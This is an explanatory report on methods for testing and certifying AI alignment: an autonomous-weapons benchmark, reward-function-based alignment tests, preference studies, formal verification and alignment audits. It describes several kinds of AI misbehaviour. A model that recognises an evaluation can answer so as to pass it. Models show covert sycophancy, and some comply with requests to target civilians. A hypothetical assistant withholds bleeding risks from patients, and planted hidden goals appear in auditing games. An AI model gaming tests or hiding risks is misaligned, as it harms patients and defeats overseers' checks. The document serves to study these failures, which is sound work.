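Still, the failure was predictable, because the conditions the researchers list for engaging a target are about how confidently and consistently the drone has identified it, and none concerns bystanders. The experiment shows that the benchmark can detect a glaring omission, but software that tries to protect bystanders and occasionally fails would be a harder test.

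A drone can raise its score for an attribute by failing the easiest observable. Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the drone earns roughly that number if it passes and no score if it fails. The attribute's score is the lowest among the observables the drone passed, and a separate confidence figure gives the share it passed. In the researchers' worked example, three observables have difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. A drone that passes all three scores 30 with 100% confidence. If it fails only the easiest one, it scores 50 with about 67% confidence. Comparing readiness levels without the confidence figures would therefore rank the worse performance higher.

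Some of the factors the benchmark varies also don't fit the term "ethical difficulty" well. For detecting vehicles, the examples are time of day, rain, fog and altitude, which make a vehicle harder to see but don't make the decision about it morally harder. Other factors, such as how many civilians are nearby, fit better.

Contractors also have to combine scores for different values, and the method they use can determine the result. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025), a paper from UNSW, compared weighting formulas for an imaginary autonomous weapon. The US Defense Department partly funded the work, though the paper does not mention ASIMOV. The researchers scored two scenarios on force protection (the military advantage of attacking) and proportionality (the ethical case for allowing the attack). The first scenario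 averaged 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second averaged 8 and 10.

One formula gave force protection a weight of 0.54 and proportionality 0.46. The first scenario then scored 9.94 (0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4) and the second 8.92, so the weapon seemed better suited to the first. Another formula, which took account of an expert's expectations, set the weights at 0.07 and 0.93. This changed the scores to 4.77 and 9.86, reversing the ranking.

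That second formula gives most weight to the attribute whose simulated behaviour differs most from what the expert expected, which may not be the one that matters most. Akay and colleagues also argue that an attribute should get less weight if it hardly varies, so casualties would count for little if they were high in every scenario. This makes some sense for choosing between scenarios, because an attribute that hardly varies does little to distinguish them. But it would be a bad rule for a certificate, since every scenario might be unacceptable. The researchers also assume that someone has already found acceptable ways to measure the ethical attributes, which is the problem ASIMOV's contractors have to solve.

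### Beyond the battlefield

DARPA hopes its approach will be useful outside the military. It chose lethal weapons because it considers them the most demanding case, harder than self-driving cars or large language models. The stakes are higher with weapons, but a targeting drone has a narrow task, a commander and a list of things it must not hit. A general-purpose model may help one person with a tax return and the next with a divorce. No doctrine sets out how it should treat each of them, and without a full list of the situations it could face, evaluators would learn little from a coverage figure of 80%.

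The programme's procedure is easier to apply elsewhere than its content. A hospital could write a Reference for honesty towards stroke patients, with Instances in which patients refuse their tablets and a named version of the assistant as the Approach. A test port might show whether the assistant had looked up the risk of bleeding before leaving it out of an answer. Its reasons for the omission would be harder to check, because there is no record of a language model's motives equivalent to a simulator's record of exactly where each bystander is standing.

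Written rules do not settle every military case. Checking a target against a forbidden list gives a yes or no answer, but judging proportionality requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage. ASIMOV also puts great weight on following the commander's intent. For a general-purpose model, a test that mainly rewarded loyalty to the user's aims would be dangerous, because some of its millions of users want help with something terrible.

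Success in civilian tests does not carry over to war. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing safety benchmarks concentrate on general social risks and neglect the legal and ethical rules of military operations. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that general-purpose models usually complied when testers asked them to find targets in drone and satellite images, and often targeted civilians.

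## Deriving an alignment test from a reward function

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) start with a mathematical description of what a person values and derive from it the questions that an agent (any system that chooses actions) must answer correctly to show that it shares those values. They look for the shortest sufficient set of questions, which they compare to a driving test that a person could give to any agent. ASIMOV's contractors, by contrast, choose scenarios first and then have to show that those scenarios cover enough.

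### Values as weights

The mathematical description is a reward function, a formula that gives every option a score. In its simplest form, it scores an option by multiplying each of the option's features by a weight and adding up the results. The features are measurable properties of the option, and the weights set how much each one counts for or against it. The formula is r = w·φ, where r is the reward, w is the list of weights and φ is the list of features.

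Suppose only two features matter, benefit to the user and harm to others, and a person gives them weights of 1 and −2. An action with a benefit of 3 and a harm of 1, written (3,1), scores 3 − 2 = 1. Doing nothing scores 0, and (3,2) scores 3 − 4 = −1. The person therefore prefers (3,1) to doing nothing, and doing nothing to (3,2).

A tester who cannot see an agent's weights can learn about them from its choices. An agent that prefers option A to option B scores A higher, so w·φA > w·φB, or w·(φA − φB) > 0. The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. With two weights, the boundary is a line and each answer rules out half of the plane. After several answers, the agent's weights must lie where all the half-spaces overlap.

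In the example, preferring (3,1) to doing nothing means that 3w₁ + w₂ > 0, and preferring doing nothing to (3,2) means that 3w₁ + 2w₂ < 0. Both can hold only if w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change any choice, so the tester can set w₁ to 1. The first preference then means that w₂ > −3, and the second means that w₂ < −1.5.

### What two questions can establish

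These two questions are a complete test if the agent only ever chooses between doing nothing and one available action, whose benefit is a whole number up to 3 and whose harm is a whole number up to 2. An agent that answers both correctly will then never make a choice that the person thinks worse. For example, rejecting (3,2) puts w₂ below −1.5, which guarantees that the agent also rejects (1,1), so the tester doesn't need to ask about (1,1).

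Both remaining questions are necessary. Without the first, the test would pass an agent with weights (1, −100), which refuses almost any harm whatever the benefit. Without the second, it would pass an agent with weights (1, 0), which ignores harm altogether. The general method for deriving a short test is to write down the inequality for every choice in the agent's world and discard those that follow from the others.

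The same test can fail outside that small world. An agent with weights (1, −2.5) passes, since it scores (3,1) at 0.5 and (3,2) at −2. But when offered (9,4), it calculates 9 − 10 = −1 and refuses, while the person calculates 9 − 8 = 1 and accepts. A pass therefore holds only for the choices the tester designed the test to cover. This error could be common. Accepting (9,4) requires a w₂ above −2.25, so if the agents that passed had w₂ values spread evenly between −3 and −1.5, half of them would wrongly refuse.

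Adding (9,4) to the test would catch those agents but not one with weights (1, −2.1), which accepts (9,4) and wrongly rejects (41,20). More comparisons of this kind would rule out more wrong weights, but not all of them. The tester could rule out the rest by asking how much benefit would exactly make up for one unit of harm. An agent that values benefit and truthfully answers "two" has the same ratio of weights as the person, so it will agree with them about every choice that these two features describe.

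This helps explain Brown and colleagues' surprising proof that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across an infinite set of environments. But the conditions matter a great deal. In the example, the tester must know that benefit and harm are the only features that count and that the agent's answer is true.

### Exact and approximate tests

Brown and colleagues analyse exact verification for rational agents, which always choose the option their own reward function scores highest. If the agent is rational, the features are right and the person's reward function is known, a test derived from that function has no false passes or false failures within its scope.

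Most people could not write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also study people whose values are implicit. The tester can then build the test from a person's answers to comparisons. In the example, the two answers bound w₂ without the person having to state that it is −2. But a mistake in the answers carries over into the test. If the person misread the second question and accepted (3,2), the tester would require a w₂ above −1.5, and an agent with exactly the person's values would fail.

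Approximate alignment allows the agent to reduce the person's reward by up to a set limit. The agent that refuses (9,4) reduces it by one unit, which might be tolerable. If the stakes were ten times higher, at (90,40), the same weights would reduce it by ten. An approximate pass, like an exact one, therefore needs a stated scope.

The researchers tried their heuristic and approximate tests, which lack the exact test's guarantee, in a continuous driving simulation and in a wide range of gridworlds, small simulated boards where an agent moves from square to square. Simulations suit this work because the researchers can write the reward functions and then check whether a pass was deserved, but they are much simpler than a conversation with a patient. Panigrahi and Patnaik, in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, extended the gridworld experiments to larger sets of actions and to rewards that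 are not weighted sums. Many human values probably need such rewards. For example, a single weight for harm can't represent the values of someone who regards four units of harm as a catastrophe rather than as four times as bad as one unit.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) drops the assumption that there is one true reward function. Its framework, Aligned-PAC, treats requirements as samples from a population and assesses whether a single system will satisfy requirements that nobody has checked yet. For the stroke assistant, a tester might collect requirements from some patients and doctors and seek a guarantee that the assistant will also meet the requirements of others like them. This approach suits cases where people disagree, but the guarantee covers only the population sampled, and that population's requirements may not capture what people actually want.

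### Whether a language model has a reward function

The billions of weights in a language model are not the weights of a reward function, and none is labelled "harm to others". Developers use rewards to adjust the model in post-training, but the finished model does not look up a score for each possible reply. At most, its choices may look as if a reward function governed them.

Researchers can test whether a reward function could fit a model's preferences by looking for cycles. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function fits, because A would have to score higher than itself. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. *Utility Engineering* (2025) collected choices between pairs of outcomes from 23 models and found that the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest. The researchers then fitted a utility function,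 which gives each outcome a score and predicts that the model is more likely to choose the outcome with the higher score. The scores predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

This is evidence that large models answer such questions coherently, but the scores may have little influence on their other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the exercise with seven models, using outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality or religion. The fitted scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low.

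The prize made no detectable difference. The judges were language models that could not see which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval that included 50%. A direct appeal to try hard produced the better piece in 76.8% of comparisons, so the models had room to improve.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence that its preferences motivate it in other contexts. This result is narrow, since a model could hold a value without writing better essays for its sake. Models did write worse essays when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an earlier study in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations. A tester would need to check separately whether preferences carry over to each kind of behaviour that a certificate covers.

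### Unknown features

The worked example began with two features that everyone agreed on. For a language model, the tester has to guess the features, and a wrong guess can produce a false pass. Suppose every harmful action in the test is also illegal. The answers then constrain only the sum of the weights on harm and illegality, so an agent that cares about the law but not about harm could pass, even though it would go wrong when a harmful action was legal.

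Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real models in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They made 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then start work on the chosen task, so that the choice had a consequence. In one experiment, the tasks were questions like those people post on Quora. The researchers scored the questions on 15 features and estimated how much each feature attracted or repelled the models.

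All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The pooled effect was −310 on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one at the baseline level only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. It would be worrying in an assistant that has to tell stroke patients about their risks, although avoiding a question when there is an alternative is different from lying to a patient who has asked one.

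The estimate also depends on labels assigned by language models, whose agreement was only moderate, at 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences could be due to other features that correlate with the labelled ones. For example, models might avoid questions that call for unwelcome truths because of the truths themselves, or because such questions tend to be personal and lack detail.

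The features can also come from a model's internal representation of a text, which is a long list of numbers. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *The Alignment Auditor*. They trained versions of models with up to eight billion weights to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from pairs of outputs, one from the trained version and one from the original.

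Their method produces a probability distribution over the possible reward weights, rather than a region with sharp edges. A wide distribution means that many different reward functions would explain the same behaviour. New pairs of outputs narrow it, much as new questions narrowed the range for w₂.

To check the result, Bou and colleagues retrained the original model with the reward they had recovered. The reward recovered after all five batches of data reduced toxicity about as much as the real reward had. After only the first batch, the recovered reward was misleading, and the model trained with it avoided toxic words by writing broken, evasive text. On the harder task of recovering a reward for helpfulness, the method identified the preferred output in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

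Of these studies, this one comes closest to deriving a language model's reward function, but it would be hard to base a certificate on it. The recovered weights apply to numbers with no plain meaning, so nobody can tell from them how strongly harm affects the model's reward. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum, and if that assumption fails, the distribution can be narrow and still wrong. In one comparison, processing the data in batches made the distribution much narrower even though accuracy was similar. The researchers could check their answer because they had chosen the true reward themselves, which an outside tester of a commercial model could not do.

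### Answers that depend on the question

A derived test also assumes that different ways of asking about the same preference give the same answer. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption using prices in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of a customer's preferences and asked two types of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In the first, they asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. In the second, they gave the prices of two items and asked how much the second price would have to change for the customer to be indifferent between them.

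Suppose a model answers that the customer would pay up to $400 for room A and $500 for room B, and the rooms cost $300 and $350. Room A is then worth $100 more to the customer than its price, and room B $150 more, so the price of B should have to rise by $50 before the customer stops preferring it. If the model instead answers that B must become $20 cheaper for the customer to prefer it, the model has reversed its own ranking.

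Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times to separate real disagreement from random variation. The two types of question gave significantly different results in 42–88% of 48 comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite choices in one to six of the 48. Even the best-fitting set of values left typical errors of 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19–45% for hotels.

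The experiment shows that a tester could derive different boundaries from the same model by changing the type of question. Ford and colleagues used only one wording for each type, and changes of wording or format, like those Oh and Demberg tested, can add variation. The experiment does not show that the models' values are unstable, because the models were estimating a customer's preferences, not reporting their own. People are inconsistent about prices too, and the researchers had no human answers for comparison.

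The order of the options can also affect the result. In the Quora experiment, six of the 20 models favoured one position so strongly that, given two equally attractive questions, they would choose the one in that position at least 76% of the time. If the right answer to both questions in the worked example came first, a model with a strong enough bias towards the first option could pass without weighing harm. A tester can guard against this by asking every question in both orders.

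*Utility Engineering* found that more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, and Wang and colleagues found the same. But the evidence for that trend weakened when they excluded models with strong position biases.

### Answers that are meant to pass

Better wording would not help if a model chose its answers to pass. Suppose an agent with weights (1, 0), which ignores harm, recognises the test and knows which answers pass. It accepts (3,1), rejects (3,2) and passes. The tester would conclude that its w₂ lies between −3 and −1.5, when it is 0. More comparisons would not expose the agent if it could work out the right answers to those too. The derivation assumes that the agent uses the same reward function in the test as it does elsewhere, and the answers alone cannot confirm this.

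Wang and colleagues accept that evaluation awareness could have influenced their results, but think their design is less exposed to it than most. Their models had to do the work they chose, and it was far from obvious which choice a tester would regard as right. An alignment test made up of hypothetical questions about whether to harm people has neither protection. A tester could borrow part of the design by giving the model real tasks in which harm to others is an unmentioned side effect. The model would then have to notice the harm before it could give the expected answer, although a model that suspected a test might still look for harm.

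## Proving that a system obeys an ethical specification

An agent that recognises a test may give the answers that pass it. Formal verification avoids this problem by analysing the system itself instead of a sample of its answers. The analyst writes a mathematical model of the system, states the specification in formal logic, and looks for a proof that the model meets the specification in every case. Such a proof is a chain of small steps, so a simple program can check it even if it was very hard to find.

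A proof applies to a mathematical model of the system, and the real system may differ from that model. For example, a proof that a lift never moves with its doors open may assume that the door sensor works. Anyone who relies on a proof therefore needs to know its assumptions as well as its conclusion.

### Choosing the least bad plan

Researchers in machine ethics, who build explicit ethical reasoning into machines, have proved that some rule-based agents follow an ethical policy. Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster presented one such agent, Ethan, in 2016, and *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes it. Ethan stores its beliefs, goals and intentions as separate items that an analyst can read. In an emergency, another program proposes plans and labels each one with the ethical principles it affects. Ethan then ranks the plans using a policy about which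 violations are worse.

Suppose an unmanned aircraft is losing power and has three places to land. Landing on a road could kill someone, landing in a field would destroy a farmer's crop, and landing at a closed airfield would break aviation rules. If the policy treats a risk to life as worst and a broken rule as least bad, Ethan should choose the airfield. If people are working on the runway, it should choose the field.

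A programmer could test a few such cases, but Dennis and colleagues used model checking, which covers all of them. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that a model checker compares every possible execution of a model of the system with a logical specification. Some checkers use the program itself instead of a model. With three principles, each plan could violate any of eight combinations, so three plans produce 512 situations (8 × 8 × 8). A computer can easily go through them all, and the checker would report any case in which Ethan picked the road when the field was available.

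Dennis and colleagues proved that Ethan violates a principle only when all its other options are worse. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) treats this as an advance on methods that classify each choice as ethical or unethical, which are little help when every option is bad. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that the checker works on the code that the agent will run. The checking happens beforehand, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

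The proof assumes that the labels are right. If the planner overlooks a tent in the field, Ethan may land on the campers without violating the proven property. The proof also takes the policy for granted, and Ethan's designers assumed that its behaviour outside emergencies was ethical by default. Ethan's cases are already presented as moral problems, like those in most moral benchmarks.

Checking the policy is part of validation. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. *An Abstract Architecture* suggests translating the formal properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can say whether they are the properties they wanted.

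### Bounding a neural network's outputs

A neural network has no ranked list of principles to examine, and it usually has too many possible inputs to test one at a time. Verifiers therefore calculate what the network could do with a whole range of inputs at once.

A tiny example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It calculates a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, replaces b with 0 if b is negative, and outputs y = a − b. The specification is that y never falls below −0.5.

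Over the full range of inputs, a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between −1 and 1, or between 0 and 1 after the replacement. These ranges allow y to be as low as 0 − 1 = −1, so the verifier cannot yet prove the specification. This bound is too low because a cannot be 0 while b is 1. The first requires both inputs to be 0, and the second requires x₁ to be 1.

The verifier can get a better answer by splitting the range of x₁ in two. If x₁ is between 0 and 0.5, then a is at least 0 and b is at most 0.5, so y is at least −0.5. If x₁ is between 0.5 and 1, then a is at least 0.5 and b is at most 1, so y is again at least −0.5. Together, the two calculations prove the specification for every input.

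A verifier can also tighten the bounds by accounting for the fact that a and b depend on the same inputs. Verifiers often do this with zonotopes, geometric shapes that *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a good compromise between speed and precision. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier must return "unknown". It can report a violation only if it finds an actual input that breaks the specification.

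An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these tools on the same problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, settled 3,108. The field is growing. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before, when eight teams competed, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

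Participants vote on which problems count, and those who propose problems tend to choose networks that the tools have some chance of handling, so the 94% doesn't measure how many useful properties verifiers can prove. Verifiers also have bugs. The winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, users have to trust the verifier, which is itself a complicated program.

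The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights and classified images. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has more than ten times as many, and the models behind ChatGPT and Claude are probably far larger. Language models are also transformers, whose calculations are harder to bound. The competition's dedicated transformer benchmark used networks with only 68,000–76,000 weights, which classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The tools had to prove that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range would not change the label, a much simpler property than honesty.

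### From classifiers to conversations

One set of problems in the competition, safeNLP, concerns chatbots and uses two small networks with about 4,000 weights each. One network is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions that could lead to harmful advice. The researchers rewrite each sentence in ways that should preserve its meaning, and a language model turns each version into a list of 30 numbers, or a point in 30 dimensions. They draw the smallest box that contains these points, and the verifier tries to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

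A proof would show that the second network correctly classifies every sentence whose numbers fall inside the box. It would not show that every paraphrase of "Are you a real nurse?" falls inside, since the researchers generated only some of them, and it would not cover the chatbot's reply. Ladner and colleagues suggest using such networks to screen messages before they reach a larger model. That could be valuable, but the larger model could still give a false answer to a correctly flagged question.

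Proofs about the language model itself are much harder. GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, or fragments of text, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier with only black-box access might have to try them all. To make the problem manageable, the verifier needs a set of inputs that can be described compactly, such as all the sentences that fit a template.

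*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to certify that the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 would predict the same next token after tiny changes to the numbers that represent a text. The researchers succeeded for 40% of 50 samples at one size of change. They had certified 54% with a smaller safety margin, but some certificates in the experiments turned out to be false. Doubling the estimated bound removed the known errors, but choosing a margin because searches found no more errors is weaker than proving that none exist.

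In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verify GPT-2 one layer at a time because current verifiers can't handle the whole model. They found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. Some of those changes may be harmless, but a better verifier could not prove that an unstable model is stable.

Even a complete proof about the next token would not cover most of a conversation. The assistant's first reply affects the patient's next message, and an omission may not mislead the patient until several exchanges later. The proof would also apply to only one set of weights, so a certifier would need separate evidence that the deployed model has those weights.

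### Checking the action instead of the network

It may be possible to avoid proving anything about the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier can examine the AI system or just its output, and in the second case the network can remain a black box. Dalrymple was then at ARIA, a British research funding agency.

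Suppose a language model proposes a one-month schedule of blood thinner doses for a stroke patient. The world model contains equations for how the body absorbs and clears the drug, with a range of values for things the doctors can't measure exactly. The specification requires the drug's level to stay between two limits. If the verifier can prove this for every value in those ranges, the hospital can consider the schedule. Otherwise, the hospital rejects it. The proof holds even if the language model has bad motives or has recognised that the hospital is testing it.

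The guarantee still depends on the equations. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for uncertainty about them. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error each day, the guarantee would be about 97% for a month and 69% for a year.

Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone cannot provide enough assurance for powerful AI. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers would accept several kinds of guarantee, from a full proof to a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. They think work could start with simpler problems, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

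Dalrymple and colleagues' more ambitious examples show how much work remains. For an AI that diagnoses patients, the world model would have to cover the human body and environmental causes of disease. For the stroke assistant, it would also have to predict what patients come to believe after a conversation. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate, so they suggest using a set of possible reactions and requiring a proof for each one. But if that set includes panic at any mention of risk, the verifier might reject every honest answer about a second stroke.

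Critics might say that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out dangerous plans reliably, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. This last reply is less convincing, because an AI could succeed by reacting to events as they happen, or it could have a good model that humans can't inspect.

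### What proof has achieved for software

Proof has already worked for some important software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls how other programs use the computer. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how seL4's designers proved that its code meets its full functional specification. This rules out several common errors that attackers exploit, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The proofs also guarantee integrity and confidentiality, so one program can't change or read another's data without permission. HACMS, a DARPA programme, used such methods to eliminate exploitable bugs.

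Fisher and colleagues credit faster processors, more automation, specialised logics, and developing code and proofs together, which is much easier than verifying existing software. Language models may reduce the labour further, and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies them to proofs about seL4. A model's wrong suggestions do little harm, because the proof checker rejects them.

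Developers can train a neural network to be easier to verify. One such network in VNN-COMP classified 83.5% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% of images against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 classified only 57.2% correctly, with 35.5% certified. Developers may therefore have to choose between a more capable model and one they can prove more about.

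An operating system like seL4 could also be useful for AI without any proof about values. A hospital could use it to stop the stroke assistant from reading other patients' records, whatever the assistant was trying to do. That would protect privacy, but it wouldn't keep the assistant honest, since the assistant needs permission to talk to its own patient. This protection would also depend on the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of computer chips.

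### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers argue that verifying alignment is impossible in principle. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) and *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) both appeal to Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from 1953. According to the theorem, no general procedure can correctly decide whether what an arbitrary program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

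The proof relies on Turing's discovery that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given assistant ever lies. To find out whether a program P stops, someone could build an assistant that runs P before answering and tells a lie once P has finished. If P never stops, the assistant never answers, so it never lies. Checking whether the assistant ever lies would therefore determine whether P stops. Since no procedure can do this for every program, the checker cannot exist.

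The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which applies the theorem to "intelligent moral machines", warns against reading it as a claim about every function. Programmers can verify a sorting program, and the designers of seL4 verified a whole microkernel. A verifier can also return "unknown", and a regulator could refuse to certify any system that gets that result.

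The theorem is also less relevant to a language model than it may seem. If the model can read and write only a limited number of tokens, it always stops, and someone could in principle check every input, although there are far too many to do so in practice. Connecting the model to tools that can run any program for any length of time could bring back the problem Rice described.

Melo and colleagues do not conclude that alignment is hopeless. They recommend that developers build it into a system's architecture, rather than try to establish it afterwards for an arbitrary model, and that they guarantee the system will stop. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants proofs, although a system that always stops can still be dishonest.

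### Defining harm and honesty

A more serious objection is that nobody can write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so a formal definition would need a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would have the same problem as definitions of deception that refer to a model's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

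A simpler substitute could fail when a capable system optimises for it. For example, an assistant banned from contradicting the medical record could still frighten patients with one-sided facts to get them to follow their treatment. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure often stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies. Developers could use more than one specification, or choose a cautious one that also forbids some harmless behaviour. The whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For instance, a carmaker can define a collision without defining exactly which images show a pedestrian. The researchers point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of the goal.

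That last point is true of many training methods, but a certifier still faces the difficulty. A panel of patients can judge a sample of conversations without agreeing on a definition of deception, but a proof about all conversations needs a definition that gives the right answer in every one. The cautious approach is more promising for narrow claims. A hospital could require the assistant to take every statement about a drug's risks from approved text, and a program could check that it did. Patients would get less flexible answers, and the assistant could still choose the wrong passage.

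### Turning intentions into specifications

Software developers face a similar problem when they ask an AI to write code. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, while another may want both 2s removed, leaving 1, 3, 4. A proof that the program meets its specification does not help a user who wanted something else. Lahiri therefore proposes that AI systems translate informal requests into precise statements, which people can correct before anyone relies on the code.

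*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) assumes an oracle that performs this translation correctly. Lahiri's article discusses what to do without one, since only the user knows what they meant. He recommends testing the specification by checking that it accepts outputs known to be correct and rejects deliberately corrupted versions.

In one case, expert reviewers approved an AI-written specification for a program that finds the items two lists have in common. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Automated tests revealed that an empty result would always pass, even when the lists overlapped. A specification that only forbids false statements has the same flaw, because an assistant that never answers would satisfy it. To test a better version, a hospital could take a conversation that patients consider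 honest, delete its warning about bleeding, and check that the specification now rejects it.

Lahiri also describes TiCoder, a system that writes several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark tasks, but the same idea could help with ethical specifications. If one definition of deception includes omissions and another doesn't, a similar system could show people a reply that leaves out the risk of bleeding and ask whether the reply is acceptable.

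Language models can already write some useful specifications. Their specifications caught one in eight of the bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. Another system, 3DGen, turned written technical standards into formal descriptions of 20 network data formats and used them to generate code with a proof of correctness. Both examples involve data structures and formats, where a mistake is usually clearly defined. Lahiri lists real-world software, with its many interacting parts, as an open problem.

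TiCoder asks the developer who requested the program, whose answer settles what the program should do. An ethical version would also lack this advantage, because patients, relatives and doctors may give different answers about the stroke assistant. Someone would have to decide whose answer counts before verification could begin.

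## Auditing a model's hidden goals and internal workings

An alignment audit is a structured investigation of a model for unwanted goals or behaviour. It can begin before anyone has written a full specification, whereas the audits that standards bodies define check a system against requirements set beforehand. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a pre-release audit of the company's Claude Opus 4 model, which looked for tendencies such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Auditors often have white-box access to the model's internals, so they can look for the cause of a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

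### From a suspicion to a cause

Suppose a hospital notices that stroke patients who use its assistant rarely seem to know that their tablets can cause bleeding. The assistant may be playing down the risk to keep patients on the drug, or it may be warning them in language they don't understand. An auditor could test these hypotheses by simulating pairs of patients who differ only in whether they have threatened to stop taking the tablets. If the assistant clearly warns the patients who haven't threatened to stop but leaves out the risk for those who have, unclear language can't be the whole explanation.

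The auditor has now found a pattern but has not yet identified a goal. The assistant may be aiming at adherence, or it may have learned that worried people prefer short answers. The auditor could search the training data for examples that rewarded adherence, or examine the model's internal activity as it leaves out the warning. Finally, to confirm the cause, the auditor could retrain the model twice, once without the suspect examples and once without the same number of unrelated examples. If the warning returns only in the first case, the auditor has good evidence that the suspect examples caused the omission.

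A goal can stay hidden until someone changes the situation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and nobody could have discovered this without moving the coin. The researchers' own method can reveal a language model's hidden goals in a similar way, by giving the model contrasting beliefs. If a model is honest only when it believes honesty earns a reward, changing that belief should change its behaviour.

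### Auditing games

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model can't tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant a goal in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to look for it. The researchers know which models have a planted goal, so they can count how many the auditors miss. If they include some harmless models, they can count false alarms too.

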